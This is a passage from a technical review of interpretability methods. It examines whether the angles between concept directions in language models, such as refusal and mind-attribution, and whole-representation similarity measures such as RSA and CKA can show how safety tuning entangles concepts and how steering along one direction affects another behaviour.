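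Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from the output weights and found that its cosine with the second detector was 0.12. They consider this a small but real alignment, because the cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and almost identical before and after instruction tuning. The word lists suggest that the alignment comes from a few shared words. Both directions add the output vector for "I" and subtract the one for "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If the vectors for different words were perpendicular and equally long, these shared words alone would produce a cosine of 0.11.

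The same model usually wraps JSON in code markers. A direction taken from the output weights detected this habit, and adding the direction eliminated it. The difference-in-means direction for the same habit was nearly perpendicular to the first. So two valid directions for one easily steered behaviour can have a cosine near zero, and a low cosine between directions for different concepts is weak evidence about how the concepts are related if the directions were computed by different methods.

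### Rescaling changes the angle

The angle between two vectors can change without changing what the network computes. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. If we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by 10, they become (1, 0) and (1, 10), with a cosine of 0.10 and an angle of 84 degrees. The next layer can compensate by dividing its weights on that coordinate by 10. For example, a reading direction of (2, 3) becomes (2, 0.3), and its dot product with the second vector is still 2 + 3 = 5.

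Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If an invertible matrix A transforms the activations, writing directions change from v to Av, while reading directions change from w to A⁻ᵀw (multiplied by the transposed inverse). The product w_B · v_A, which determines the effect of steering, stays the same. The cosine between v_A and v_B generally changes, unless A only rotates the space or scales it uniformly. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity that can change while the model's function stays the same is a property of a particular set of weights. Cosines between the queries and keys inside an attention head are an example, because the queries and keys can be rescaled in ways that leave the head's output unchanged.

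The residual stream allows much less freedom, because most transformers normalise it before each layer uses it. The Llama models divide the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. In the example, the stretch leaves the root mean square of (1, 0) at 0.71 but raises that of (1, 1) from 1 to 7.1. The normalisation therefore divides the second activation by about seven times as much as before and the first by the same amount as before, and no fixed change to the next layer's weights can undo this. Rotations and uniform scaling do not cause this problem, and they preserve every cosine, so the cosine between two directions in the residual stream of Llama-3-8B is a definite property of that model.

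But normalisation rules out only exact equivalence. If one coordinate holds an average share of the squared length of a 4,096-dimensional activation, doubling it changes the root mean square by about 0.04%. A model with that coordinate doubled and the weights adjusted to compensate would behave almost identically. Two concept directions that lie mostly within a few dimensions could therefore have quite different angles in two models that are hard to tell apart by their behaviour. The angle is also ambiguous within a single model, because each layer applies its own normalisation gains to the stream, so the angle between two directions at a layer's input differs from their angle in the stream.

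### The causal inner product

If the ordinary dot product has no special status, perhaps another inner product does. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for one at the model's output, where the reading directions are known. The model compares its final activation λ with an output vector γ for each token in the vocabulary:

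P(token | text) ∝ exp(λ · γ)

Replacing γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves every probability unchanged, so learning to predict text doesn't single out an inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch chose one on principle. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. They required separable concepts to be perpendicular, and assumed that a randomly chosen token's value on one such concept is uncorrelated with its value on the other. Several inner products satisfy this, and they used the simplest:

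⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. Using this causal inner product is the same as whitening the space (rescaling it so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction) and then taking ordinary dot products.

Whitening removes the dependence on scale. Suppose the two coordinates of the output vectors were originally uncorrelated and each had variance 1. After the stretch, the second coordinate has variance 100, so the causal inner product divides its contribution by 100. The cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 10) is then 1/√(1 + 100/100) = 0.71, as it was before the stretch.

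The formula also turns reading directions into writing directions. The difference between the output vectors for "queen" and "king" can be used to read gender from the final activation. Multiplying this difference by Cov(γ)⁻¹ should give a vector that changes gender without changing any concept separable from it. In LLaMA-2-7B, adding this vector to the final activation raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but not those of "King" over "king". Most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the new inner product, and most of the exceptions were concepts with related meanings, such as different pairs of languages.

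The method has two drawbacks as a test of entanglement. It covers only the final layer, while researchers usually extract concept directions from the middle layers. And because Park and colleagues chose the inner product to make separable concepts perpendicular, a right angle is poor evidence that the model represents two concepts separately.

### When independent concepts are perpendicular

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derived perpendicularity from the training data instead of assuming it. In their mathematical model, each token corresponds to a set of yes-or-no concepts, and a context fixes some of these concepts and leaves others open. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are independent in the data. Let g₁ and g₀ be the output vectors of two tokens that differ only in A, and let f be the final activation for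 a context that leaves both concepts open. The log odds between the two tokens are then (g₁ − g₀) · f.

Now extend the context so that it fixes B at the value the two tokens share, giving the activation f′. Learning about B says nothing about A, so a model with correct probabilities must give the same odds as before. Therefore

(g₁ − g₀) · (f′ − f) = 0

Under the theorem, the direction that reads A is perpendicular to the direction that writes B, so the product w_A · v_B from the start of the section is zero. The theorem therefore concerns function. Extending it to two reading directions or two writing directions requires the further assumption that each concept's reading and writing directions coincide. Jiang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, pushes each concept's two directions toward alignment in a simplified version of the training problem. Their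 average cosine was 0.97 to 0.99 in small simulations, but the match was much weaker in LLaMA-2.

If the conditions hold, an angle far from 90 degrees means the two concepts are correlated in the training data. A right angle doesn't show that they are independent, because concepts in the simulations usually ended up nearly perpendicular even when they depended on each other.

The projections of activations onto two directions can be correlated even when the directions are perpendicular. For example, if two coordinates of the activations are always equal, the projections onto (1, 0) and (0, 1) are identical. Teneggi and Sulam (2024) point out that such correlations are possible in image classifiers in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*.

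### Does whitening make everything perpendicular?

A follow-up by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the causal inner product to concepts without an opposite, such as "animal". It found that the vector for a general concept is perpendicular to the difference between the vector for a more specific concept and the general one (for example, "mammal" minus "animal").

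*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, applied the same code to emotions and to five categories of about a hundred random words each. The nonsense categories showed the same right angles as the animals, and so did joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) then found the same geometry in random, untrained output vectors.

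Real directions overlap more than random ones because they crowd into a few high-variance dimensions. Whitening removes this crowding, and the remaining overlap is close to chance. In the 2,048 dimensions of the post's Gemma model, chance overlap means cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

The follow-up team replied in the comments that the plot for joy and sadness didn't use a direction for joy, and that the cosine was 0.22 when they estimated both directions. They also agreed that their original experiments lacked baselines, and added several. When they replaced each general concept with a random one, the right angles disappeared, so high dimensionality alone doesn't explain them. But when they randomly reassigned the output vectors to words, the right angles remained, because the words for "mammal" are also among the words for "animal". When they then estimated the two vectors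 from separate sets of words, the right angles disappeared for the reassigned vectors but remained for the real ones.

This is a good defence of the claim about hierarchies, but it doesn't make a right angle informative for an ordinary pair of concepts, because nonsense concepts produce one too. The cosine between "sad" and "joy" is 0.22, about ten standard deviations from chance, but it is positive even though the two emotions have opposite meanings. The paper's explanation is that some contexts make both words more likely, so the two needn't be opposed. A whitened cosine therefore needs the same comparison with control concepts as an ordinary one.

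### Activations and output weights use different directions

The causal inner product would be more convincing if it mattered which directions it stretches. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested this by mapping concept directions from one language onto another, with four language pairs in each of 17 models. They found no advantage to using the real axes instead of random ones. Whitening the directions before mapping them beat the plain method in 50.3% of cases, while whitening with a fake covariance matrix, which had the same variances along randomly chosen axes, beat the plain method in 51.0%.

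The test led Acharya and colleagues to look at where concept directions lie relative to those axes, which they sorted from the most to the least variance among the output vectors. On average, the axes that hold 93% of the variance contain only half of the squared length of a difference in means from the final layer, compared with 76% for random directions. By a related measure, concept directions leaned further towards the low-variance axes than random directions did in 13 of the 17 models, though not in the two Llama 3.2 models. Differences between output vectors leaned towards the high-variance axes in all four models where they checked this.

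Park, Choe and Veitch's formula predicts this kind of contrast. Suppose the output vectors have variance 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and a concept's reading direction is (1, 1). Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives the writing direction (0.25, 4), which lies almost entirely along the low-variance axis. The match is only qualitative, and the failed language test is a reason to treat it with caution.

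The same algebra shows that writing directions need a different inner product from reading directions. If a writing direction is Cov(γ)⁻¹ times a reading direction, the inner product for writing directions must use Cov(γ), rather than its inverse, to give the same angles as the one for reading directions. Applying the published formula directly to differences in mean activations therefore stretches the components that it should shrink under the theory.

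### How much of a direction affects the output?

A cosine gives every dimension equal weight, but later layers respond to some far more than others. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this sensitivity in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For an activation h, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in h into changes in the scores of all the possible next tokens. The causal capacity of a direction v is the standard deviation of the changes Jv, with each token weighted by its current probability. It equals √(vᵀGv), where

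G = Jᵀ F J

and F is a matrix that depends only on the current token probabilities. Typically, the sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, around 1% of the residual stream.

Concept directions lie only partly in the sensitive dimensions. Differences in means had 90% more capacity than random directions, and probes had 38% more. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1% of the dimensions were equally sensitive and the rest had no effect. A direction with 90% more capacity than a random one would then have less than 4% of its squared length in the sensitive dimensions. The rest could produce almost any cosine with another concept direction without affecting the output.

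Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only the most sensitive directions. These probes steered better than ordinary ones, by a median of 17% to 118% depending on the model, while their median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe finds therefore helps detect concepts but has little effect on what the model writes.

G also gives an angle that is more closely related to function. If we replace the dot product v_A · v_B with v_Aᵀ G v_B, the cosine equals the correlation between the changes that small steering steps along v_A and v_B make to the token scores. Directions that overlap only in insensitive dimensions would have a cosine near zero. Unlike the ordinary cosine, this one depends on the context, because G does.

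In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), who created the causal inner product, also replaced the single covariance over the vocabulary with a geometry that depends on the model's current predictions. They point out that adding a probe to an activation treats a reading direction as a writing direction. They instead add the probe to the average output vector under the model's current predictions, then find the activation that would produce the result. They proved that, for an ideal probe, this reaches a given reading while changing the output distribution as little as possible. In one test, they steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs to third-person ones. The usual method temporarily made the irrelevant word "to" much more likely, while theirs moved probability directly from words like "maintain" to words like "maintains".

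For entanglement, the most useful quantity is the local version of w_B. If concept B shows up in particular tokens, such as "cannot" for refusal, one can compute it as the gradient of those tokens' total probability with respect to the activation. The dot product of that gradient with v_A predicts how a small step towards A changes B. Shafran and Geva found that the best direction for promoting a concept varies a lot between contexts, with cosines below 0.2 in most of their models even in late layers. A prediction from one prompt may therefore fail on another, so the dot product has to be averaged over many prompts where B's behaviour matters.

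## What do RSA and CKA measure, and can they answer the question?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare how two systems represent the same inputs. The systems might be a base model and its tuned version, two layers of one model, or a model and a brain. A cosine compares two directions inside a single representation, so neither RSA nor CKA can replace the cosine between safety and mind-attribution in Llama-3-8B. Both can show how much the overall arrangement of concepts changed during tuning, and RSA can test whether the new arrangement matches a prediction. But either score can fall while the model's behaviour stays the same, or stay high while two concepts move closer together.

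### RSA on four texts

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to compare brain recordings with computational models. Nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which point in a brain scan, so researchers can't compare the activations number by number. RSA instead measures the distance between responses to every pair of inputs within each system, then compares the two tables of distances.

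Suppose we run four texts through a base model and through two imaginary tuned versions of it, and get these activations:

| Text | Base | Tilted | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful wedding | (1, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | (1, 2) |
| Gloomy wedding | (1, −1) | (0.4, −0.8) | (1, −2) |
| Cheerful meeting | (−1, 1) | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−1, 2) |
| Gloomy meeting | (−1, −1) | (−1.6, −0.8) | (−1, −2) |

In the base model, the wedding direction (weddings minus meetings) is (2, 0) and the cheerfulness direction is (0, 2), so their cosine is 0. In the tilted model, the cheerfulness direction is (1.2, 1.6) and the cosine is 0.6. In the stretched model, the cheerfulness direction is twice as long as in the base model, but the cosine is still 0.

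The squared distances between the texts are:

| Pair of texts | Base | Tilted | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same occasion, different mood (two pairs) | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Same mood, different occasion (two pairs) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cheerful wedding and gloomy meeting | 8 | 12.8 | 20 |
| Gloomy wedding and cheerful meeting | 8 | 3.2 | 20 |

RSA correlates the six distances in one model with the six in another. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation with the base model is 0.56 for the tilted model and 0.69 for the stretched one. According to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), the original RSA proposal used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the ranks of the distances. Spearman's correlation is 0 for the tilted model and 0.87 for the stretched one. An RSA score therefore means little unless the reader knows which types of correlation and distance it uses.

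### CKA on the same four texts

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. Let X be a matrix with one row for each text, containing the base model's activations, and let Y be the same for a tuned model. First, subtract from each column its average, which is already zero here. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

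where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY multiplies one coordinate of the base model by one coordinate of the tuned model and adds up the products over the texts. For the tilted model, the rows of XᵀY are (4, 0) and (2.4, 3.2), and their squares add up to 32. XᵀX has rows (4, 0) and (0, 4) and norm 5.66. YᵀY has rows (5.44, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.56) and norm 6.60. So

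CKA = 32 / (5.66 × 6.60) = 0.86

For the stretched model, the calculation is 80 / (5.66 × 16.49), which is also 0.86, and the two values are equal before rounding. CKA fell by the same amount when the two concepts moved towards each other as when one of them only became stronger, so a drop in CKA doesn't show that training changed the angle between them.

If CKA is exactly 1, the two models arrange the texts in the same shape, up to size and rotation, so every angle between difference-in-means directions built from those texts is also the same. A value close to 1 doesn't guarantee this. Suppose we add French translations of the four texts, and both models represent language as a third coordinate, 3 for English and −3 for French. The CKA between the base model and the tilted one rises to 0.996, although the angle between weddings and cheerfulness still differs by 37 degrees between the two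 models. This happens because CKA, as Kornblith and colleagues show, compares the principal components of the two representations and weights each comparison by the product of their variances. Language has nine times the variance of mood or occasion in the base model, so it gets about 81 times the weight.

Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the activations, or multiplying them by the same number, doesn't change CKA. RSA has the same invariances if it compares Euclidean distances using a correlation. Some versions of RSA instead base the distance on the correlation between two activation vectors, which a rotation can change. Stretching one coordinate changes both CKA and RSA.

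Kornblith and colleagues chose these invariances because a measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation would be useless with a few hundred prompts and 4,096 dimensions. They proved that such a measure gives the same score to any two full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as inputs. But because CKA doesn't ignore all of these transformations, it has the same problem as cosines. A rescaling that later layers can undo can still change the score.

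CKA works well for finding corresponding layers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, then looked for the layer of one network most similar to a given layer of another. With CKA, the most similar layer was the corresponding one 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for several measures based on canonical correlation.

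### How the two methods are related

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that the two methods are almost the same. Let K be a model's table of inner products between texts. The squared distance between texts i and j is

D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij

We centre the distance table by subtracting each row's and each column's average and adding back the overall average. This removes the first two terms and leaves −2 times the centred table of inner products. The cosine between two centred distance tables is therefore exactly the linear CKA. For the base and tilted models, both calculations give 0.86.

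Without centring, the cosine between two distance tables is misleadingly high because distances are never negative. With three inputs, for example, the squared distances might be 4, 1 and 1 in one system and 0, 9 and 9 in the other. The first system mainly separates the two inputs that the second places at the same point. CKA is 0, but the cosine between the uncentred tables is 1/3. Williams gives a similar example and notes that the uncentred score for three points in a plane can't be lower than 1/3.

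The usual versions of RSA and CKA often agree on real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) used both to compare people's brain responses to scenes, and the two methods' scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. They can also disagree, partly because RSA with Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two representations can have all their distances in the same order and still have a low CKA. CKA can also be calculated in several ways, and *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) warns that the choice of estimator can greatly affect the score.

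### What they can add to a cosine

RSA can extend the comparison with control concepts to a whole set of concept directions. A researcher could build directions for 40 concepts, including safety and mind-attribution, in both the base and the tuned model, and compute the distance between every pair in each model. RSA would then compare the two tables of 780 distances, with concepts as its inputs instead of single texts. If the tables have a correlation of 0.95 and the safety–mind pair is one of the few whose distance changed, then tuning did something unusual to that pair. If the correlation is 0.5, tuning rearranged most concepts and a shift of 25 degrees may be ordinary.

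*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) used CKA for this kind of before-and-after comparison to study how networks lose an old skill while learning a new one. It found that the changes were concentrated in the deeper layers. A researcher can use this result to decide which layers to examine, but not to identify which concepts moved.

RSA can also test a specific hypothesis. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how neuroscientists compare the distance table that a theory predicts with the measured one. Suppose tuning merged weddings and cheerfulness into a single scale, on which the cheerful wedding scores 2, the gloomy wedding and the cheerful meeting both score 0, and the gloomy meeting scores −2. The predicted squared distances are then 16 between the two extremes, 0 between the two mixed texts and 4 for every other pair.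 These predictions have a correlation of 0.38 with the base model's distances, 0.98 with the tilted model's and 0.26 with the stretched model's. RSA with a predicted table can thus distinguish the two tuned models, which CKA couldn't.

For safety training, the four kinds of text could be harmful and harmless requests that do or do not attribute a mind to something. If training entangled the two concepts, harmful texts and mind-attributing texts should be closer together after tuning than before. A researcher should also test rival tables, such as one built from word counts, because shared vocabulary can produce the same pattern. If the predicted table fit the tuned model well and the base model poorly, that would be evidence that the geometry changed as predicted, but not that behaviour changed.

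### Why CKA can't compare prompts about A with prompts about B

In CKA, row 1 of X and row 1 of Y have to come from the same input, because XᵀY multiplies them together. CKA therefore can't meaningfully compare a model's activations on wedding prompts with its activations on cheerful prompts, since nothing pairs the first wedding prompt with the first cheerful one. If the two sets differ in size, the formula can't be computed.

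If the two sets of prompts are the same size, CKA can be computed, but its value depends on the order of the prompts. For example, if we compare the base model's four activations with themselves, CKA is 1. If we swap the last two rows in one copy, CKA is 0.5, even though the model and the texts are the same.

Sometimes the inputs have a natural pairing, so CKA is well defined. For example, a researcher might write 200 scenarios, each with a version at a wedding and a version that is merely cheerful. CKA then measures whether the model arranges the scenarios in the same way in both versions, and it would probably be high because both versions of a scenario share a topic. Concept directions are differences between means, and CKA removes those differences by centring each set separately. If every wedding activation were its cheerful counterpart plus some fixed vector, CKA would be 1 whatever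 that vector was.

### Few inputs and many dimensions

CKA can be high for two models that have nothing in common. If both models produce random activations in a space with thousands of dimensions, the activations for different texts are nearly perpendicular and about equally long. Each model's table of inner products therefore has large numbers on the diagonal, where each text is compared with itself, and small numbers everywhere else. CKA is high because the two tables share this pattern.

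Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for this chance level. When both models have d dimensions and there are n inputs, it simplifies to

d / (d + n + 1)

For two models with 4,096 dimensions, the chance level is 0.95 with 200 prompts, 0.80 with 1,024 and 0.29 with 10,000. Real activations concentrate in fewer dimensions, so the actual chance level is lower, but it can still be substantial.

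Murphy and colleagues tested CKA by comparing image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 images, and with magnetic recordings of people looking at 1,854 images. They then shuffled the brain responses so that each image was paired with the response to a different one. Shuffling lowered CKA only slightly for the scans and made no difference for the magnetic recordings, so most of the apparent similarity had nothing to do with the images.

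The standard remedy is an unbiased estimator, which removes the diagonal's contribution. This debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled responses. For the correctly paired responses, it was slightly positive in the scans and about zero in the magnetic recordings. RSA in its usual form avoids this bias because it leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the average distance, so its Pearson correlation averages exactly zero over all possible shuffles.

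In a comparison between a base model and its tuned version, the bias would mostly hide changes. With 200 prompts, ordinary CKA could be close to 1 even if tuning had considerably rearranged the texts' representations. Using more inputs helps. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable across random subsets of 10,000 images.

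The sampling noise that lengthens concept directions also inflates the distances between concepts, so even two concepts with identical true means appear to be some distance apart. Cross-validated distances fix this. One splits each concept's texts into two halves, computes the difference between the two concepts in each half, and takes the dot product of the two differences:

D_AB = (a₁ − b₁) · (a₂ − b₂)

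Here a₁ and a₂ are the mean activations for concept A in the two halves, and b₁ and b₂ are those for concept B. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. If two concepts have identical true means, the estimated distance between them is therefore zero on average, though individual estimates can be negative.

Errors can also add false structure to the similarity table. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) show in *Representational structure or task structure* that the usual way of estimating responses from noisy brain scans does this. Something similar could happen with language models if a researcher uses the same texts in both, because an unusual text would shift a concept's mean in both models and make their tables agree too well. The comparison here matches concepts, not individual texts, so a researcher can avoid this by giving each model its own sample of texts.

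### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compute the similarity for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be above the average chance score even if the models are unrelated. Deeper models have more pairs.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that this affected evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a prominent 2024 claim that models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable, even between models trained on text and models trained on images. Part of the evidence was that larger models had higher similarity scores. But larger models usually have more dimensions and more layers, both of which raise the scores that unrelated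 models would get.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both with a permutation null. They kept one model's activations fixed, shuffled the inputs of the other and recomputed the score many times to find out what values arise when the inputs don't match. If τ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, then the calibrated score is

(observed − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. When the reported number is the maximum over all layer pairs, each shuffle has to go through the same search. One applies the same shuffle to every layer, recomputes all the pairs and keeps the maximum. Correcting each pair separately and then picking the best one isn't enough.

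They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. A measure based only on whether two models give each input the same nearest neighbours kept a correlation of about 0.85. So more capable language models match vision models more closely on which inputs are near each other, but there is little evidence that they match on the overall layout.

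If many prompts in a concept study come from the same few templates, they are not interchangeable, and the shuffles should respect the template groups. The similarity between a base model and its tuned version will almost always exceed a permutation null, because the tuned model started as a copy of the base model. The researcher therefore still needs control concepts.

### A few texts or features can decide the score

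If one text's activation is far enough from all the others, it dominates the table. CKA between the base model and a copy falls towards 0.47 when the gloomy meeting moves a very long way in the copy, even though the other three texts haven't moved. With 10,000 texts spread evenly over the same four points, moving one text far enough would lower CKA to about 0.0001.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this result and tested it on an image classifier. They shifted the activations for one class of images in a direction that brought them no closer to the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations dropped to nearly zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the activations for a single image had the same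 effect, but the shift had to be much larger.

Davari and colleagues then trained the network to produce patterns of CKA scores that they chose, including pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, while keeping its outputs nearly the same. Its accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. They say they don't mean to discredit CKA, since some of these changes may never occur in ordinary training, and they recommend using several measures together. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) found that disturbing 2% of the inputs could bring CKA close to zero. It proposes measures that depend only on the order of distances, which puts a fixed limit on the effect of outliers.

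Features can dominate in the same way as texts. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary digits to output an easy feature, the value of one digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer, and it was the only one visible in the first two principal components. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

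Since CKA weights components by their variance, it would mostly measure whether two such networks represent the easy feature in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues also found that features learned earlier tend to take up more variance than features learned later. If this holds for language models, a distinction that safety training adds late could control refusals and still have almost no effect on CKA. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt found that deleting the low-variance components of a representation barely changes CKA, even when doing so makes a classifier trained on the representation much less accurate.

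Activity unrelated to the task can hide a real similarity. Imagine a copy of the base model with 98 extra coordinates that vary independently of mood, occasion and each other, and each vary as much as mood or occasion does. With enough texts, the CKA between the two models is √(2/100) = 0.14, even though the copy contains everything in the original and later layers could ignore the rest. The cosine between weddings and cheerfulness would still be about 0, because the extra coordinates average out.

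Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to train networks to solve a task in new ways by penalising each new network for being similar to an earlier one. They point out that a network penalised using CKA or RSA could keep the old solution and add irrelevant activity, which can push either score arbitrarily close to zero. They instead penalised how well the new network's activity could predict the old network's activity, which extra activity doesn't reduce.

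### The same behaviour with different tables

Even without outliers or noise, two networks can do the same thing but have different distance tables. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four artificial neurons that respond to a compass direction. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the input and its own preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

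If the neurons prefer north, east, south and west, each of those four inputs activates exactly one neuron, and the inner product between any two inputs is 0. If all the preferences are turned by 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally, and neighbouring inputs share one neuron and have an inner product of 0.5. A linear readout recovers the direction perfectly in both cases. But the CKA between the two arrangements is 0.82, and the RSA correlation is undefined because all the distances in the first arrangement are equal.

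This matters for before-and-after comparisons because Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that ordinary training can cause such a code to drift. The drift changes the distance table but not the network's function. The argument applies only where the inputs have a symmetry and the task preserves it, so it is more relevant to months or compass directions than to safety.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives a more general result for two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x. As in the rescaling example for cosines, W₂ can compensate for any invertible transformation of the hidden activations W₁x. The tilted and stretched models differ from the base model by such a transformation, so either could behave exactly like it. To illustrate this freedom, Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's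 outputs.

Changing only W₂, by contrast, changes the network's behaviour but not its hidden activations. Safety training could similarly change only how later layers use a representation, in which case CKA and RSA would both be exactly 1 at the layer that contains it.

Braun and colleagues also found conditions under which the freedom disappears. The training data fully determine the table of inner products between inputs if the network solves its task while minimising either the sum of its squared weights or the combined size of its hidden activations and output weights. Robustness to noise in the weights forces a network into such a solution, but good generalisation and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. The paper's simulations of nonlinear networks showed the same pattern. Whether language models are close to such a solution is an empirical question. The normalisation between their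 layers also rules out some exact substitutions.

### When similarity does track function

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks leave networks little freedom. They consider two networks with similar architectures that solve the same task, one hard enough to need nearly all of each network's nonlinear units. They prove that if one network's activations are a linear transformation of the other's, plus a constant, at two neighbouring layers, then the individual units in the earlier layer must match one to one. This is because a unit such as a ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, produces a kink in the network's response. A linear transformation can't remove or create a kink, so the two networks' kinks must line up.

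In a second set of theorems, a match between networks at the last layer implies a match at earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that for sufficiently hard tasks, the choice of similarity measure matters little, because networks that match by a loose standard will also match by a strict one. This is a serious answer to the elephant example, which uses a linear network and so lacks the kinks that the theorems depend on.

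The theorem is less useful for comparing a base model with its tuned version. The two are trained for different tasks, and it isn't clear that either needs nearly all of its units. Even when ReLU units match perfectly, each unit can have a different scale in the two networks. Rescaling units changes CKA, so CKA can be low even when the theorem holds.

CKA also has a simpler connection to function. If we give each text a random score and put the scores in a vector z, a very simple linear readout has the weights Xᵀz in one model and Yᵀz in the other, and its predictions are XXᵀz and YYᵀz. Averaging the dot product of the two sets of predictions over all possible random scores and normalising it gives exactly the linear CKA. A high CKA therefore means that simple readouts trained on the two models would mostly agree, on average across all ways of scoring the texts. Scoring texts by whether they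 attribute a mind to something is only one of those ways, and the readout for it could change completely without much effect on the average.

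## Does the angle between two directions predict what steering one does to the other?

The angle only weakly predicts how steering along one direction affects the other behaviour. Ong and colleagues steered three models along about 50 behaviours each, and the cosine between two steering directions explained between 1% and 19% of the variation in how much steering towards one behaviour changed the other. Cosine was better at finding pairs of directions that have similar effects on a third behaviour. Most published cases in which aligned directions had similar effects are closer to this than to steering towards one behaviour changing the other.

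### Building a cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues started from a list of 67 behaviours, including empathy, humour, asking clarifying questions and strictness in refusing. For each one they took about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and computed the difference in means at a middle layer. They did this in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

They then steered each model along each direction while it answered 96 prompts, which ranged from vague requests ("Book me a flight.") to borderline-harmful ones. They used five steering strengths, all weak enough to keep the text coherent, and sampled four answers per prompt at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 answers per model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

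Suppose that raising the strength of steering towards humour from −2 to 2 in steps of 1 raises the average empathy score on a prompt from 2.0 to 2.4 in steps of 0.1. The slope is then 0.1 points per unit of steering strength. Entry (i, j) of the cross-effect matrix is the average slope over all prompts when the researchers steer along direction i and score behaviour j. Row i therefore shows how steering towards behaviour i affects each behaviour, and column j shows how steering along each direction affects behaviour j.

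Steering along some directions did not change even the corresponding behaviour. Ong and colleagues removed the rows for these directions, leaving 52, 52 and 47 steerable behaviours in the three models, but kept the columns for all behaviours.

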